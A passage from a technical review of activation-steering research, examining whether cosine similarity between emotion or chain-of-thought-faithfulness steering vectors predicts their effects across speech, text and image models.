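| Fear, Hindi stories | 2.4% | 32.7% | 1.3% |

The module without GELU could still have learned to add the same vector to every text, so its poor results suggest that no single vector works well. They don't prove this, because training was unstable. When the researchers varied only the number of components, the result for anger ranged from 2.4% to 100%.

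The measure of success is also narrow. The researchers trained the module to raise the probability of an emotion word, then counted how often the model produced that word. A module could learn to do this without using whatever the model uses to distinguish angry texts from fearful ones.

### Steering a speech model

Kuli added an emotion vector at three layers of the speech model Moshi while it read 720 emotionally neutral sentences aloud. The words were fixed, so only the delivery could change. A speech classifier then estimated the probability of each emotion.

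| Vector added | Target emotion | Strongest other emotion | Target emotion in real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.18 | happy, 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Happy | 0.48 | surprised, 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Sad | 0.65 | happy, 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Surprised | 0.14 | happy, 0.46 | 0.46 |

The angry and surprised vectors mostly made the classifier label the voice as happy. Kuli did not test the recordings on human listeners. The vectors clearly affected the speech, because each one lowered the probability of neutral speech from about 0.6 to 0.13 or less, while four random vectors of the same length left it between 0.53 and 0.60.

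Kuli attributes the misses to the geometry of the vectors. The sad direction was far closer to the sad direction from other speakers than to any other emotion's direction. The angry and happy directions were also closest to their own counterparts, but by margins of only 0.05 and 0.01. Yet the happy vector, which had the smallest margin, still produced mainly happy speech. A small margin can therefore predict that several vectors will have similar effects, but not which emotion they will produce. Even that pattern is tentative because it is based on only four emotions.

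The model had more information about these emotions than the vectors could make it express. A probe at layer 24 distinguished angry, happy and surprised clips with 68% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of the problem was that Moshi's voice conveys anger poorly. When Kuli fed real angry recordings through the model and had it reproduce them, their anger score fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Even a correct direction can't make a model express an emotion it has trouble producing. This doesn't explain the failure for surprise, which Moshi reproduced much better.

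Kuli also removed the direction that the emotion vectors had most in common. Removing half of it raised the anger score from 0.18 to 0.29 and lowered the happiness score from 0.33 to 0.16, so anger scored higher than happiness. Removing all of it reduced the anger score to 0.02. Surprise did not recover at either setting.

Subtracting one emotion's centroid from another's to make a contrast vector cancels what the two emotions share. That shared part seems necessary for turning neutral speech into angry speech. An angry-minus-surprised contrast might still turn surprised speech into angry speech, because surprised speech already contains the shared part, but Kuli did not test this.

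### Cosine and transfer between text and images

Zeng and colleagues directly tested whether cosine similarity predicts steering. They extracted contrasts from text and images in three models and used each contrast to steer both text and image outputs. A language model judged whether the steered or unsteered output showed more of the concept. For each concept, the researchers computed recovery, as defined above, and averaged it over a range of steering strengths.

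Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the cosine between the text and image contrasts had a Spearman correlation of 0.38 with recovery. The Pearson correlation was 0.22, which is not significantly different from zero with 63 points. The points are also not independent, since each concept appears at three layer ranges in each model. When text contrasts steered images in UniAR, the Spearman correlation was 0.76.

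Emotion shows why the overall correlation is weak. The text and image contrasts for happy minus sad had a cosine of 0.47 in UniAR's middle layers, whereas in Emu3.5 the cosines between text and image contrasts were close to zero for every concept except colour. Yet in every model, the text contrast for emotion had more than 80% of the image contrast's effect on images in at least one range of layers. Averaged over all models and layer ranges, recovery for emotion was 0.95 in both directions.

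Recovery was high in Emu3.5 and Liquid partly because its denominator, the effect of image contrasts on images, was only about half as large as in UniAR. For text contrasts that steered images, recovery averaged 1.10 in Emu3.5 and 1.20 in Liquid over all concepts, so text contrasts steered images better than image contrasts did. Zeng and colleagues note that cosine predicted recovery best where the comparison vector worked well. The weak overall correlation may therefore come from noisy ratios as well as from a weak relationship between cosine and steering effect.

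### Transfer without a shared direction

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, report vectors that transfer between datasets even though the cosine between them is near zero. They studied the reasoning a model writes before its answer rather than emotion. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. To build a steering vector, they took the average hidden state for reasoning that mentioned the hint and subtracted the average for reasoning that left it out.

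They built such vectors from the question sets MMLU (school and professional subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and BBH (varied reasoning puzzles). In Gemma-3 12B, steering with each set's own vector raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

When the researchers applied a vector to a different question set, its effect depended almost entirely on that set. Across the study's three models, the transferred effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the target set's own vector, but only 0.22 with the vector's effect on its original set. Measuring both effects on the same questions inflates the 0.97 figure. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions, the correlation was about 0.75.

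The vectors from MMLU and GPQA had a cosine of 0.78, so transfer between them is unsurprising. The BBH vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector but still worked on MMLU. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour does not require a shared direction, but the BBH vector comes from layer 3 and the MMLU vector from layer 10. The layers in between could turn the BBH vector's effect into a change along the MMLU vector's direction, in which case the model would use a shared direction.

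In the same study, the researchers also compared vectors within one layer. Two vectors they found by optimisation had cosines of at most 0.04 in magnitude with the averaged ones, which makes them nearly orthogonal. All four construction methods had similar effects on MMLU, between 24 and 28 points. But the published cosines are for GPQA, where the averaged vector's effect of 6 points was too small to distinguish from zero. The small effects on GPQA make these cosines weaker evidence that nearly orthogonal vectors can have similar effects.

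There are two other reasons for caution. Tripling the strength of the push barely changed the effect on MMLU, which was 28, 26 and 28 points at three strengths. One would expect a stronger push along a relevant direction to have a larger effect, unless the effect had already reached its maximum. The experiments also included no random vectors. If almost any disturbance of this size made Gemma mention hints on MMLU, unrelated vectors would appear to transfer, and the effect would depend on the question set, as the researchers found.

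In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from the three question sets had cosines between 0.33 and 0.46, far above chance, but steering had almost no effect on MMLU or BBH and only a small effect on GPQA.

### Why cosine and effect can differ

Under the gradient formula, perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. Suppose hidden states have two entries and g = (1, 1), so that raising either entry by 1 raises the measured anger by 1. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) then raises the measured anger equally, although the two vectors have a cosine of 0. This can happen in a model if later layers combine several signs of anger, such as insults and accusations of unfairness, and each corpus contains mainly one of them.

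Two vectors can also share a small component that affects the model's behavior, while the rest of each vector has no effect. This may have happened with the emotion vectors from stories and photographs in the vision-language models.

Conversely, a contrast can align closely with one that changes the output and still have no effect itself. Suppose g = (0, 1), so only the second entry affects the output, and anger minus fear is (3, 1) in corpus A and (3, 0) in corpus B. The cosine between the contrasts is 0.95, but only the contrast from A changes the output. The first entry might reflect that angry texts in both corpora are political, which makes the contrasts similar without making the model's writing angrier.

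Even a very high cosine between two contrasts therefore doesn't guarantee that they have similar effects. If A's contrast has a cosine of 0.3 with g and 0.9 with B's contrast, then the cosine between B's contrast and g can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. At the same length, B's contrast could have more than twice the effect of A's, or a weaker effect in the opposite direction.

These extremes occur only if the difference between the two contrasts points along g. If that difference is unrelated to g, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so B's contrast has about 90% of the effect of A's. If the cosine between the contrasts is 0.2, the expected share falls to 20%. So when at least one of the vectors is known to work, cosine should predict steering on average, with many exceptions for individual pairs.
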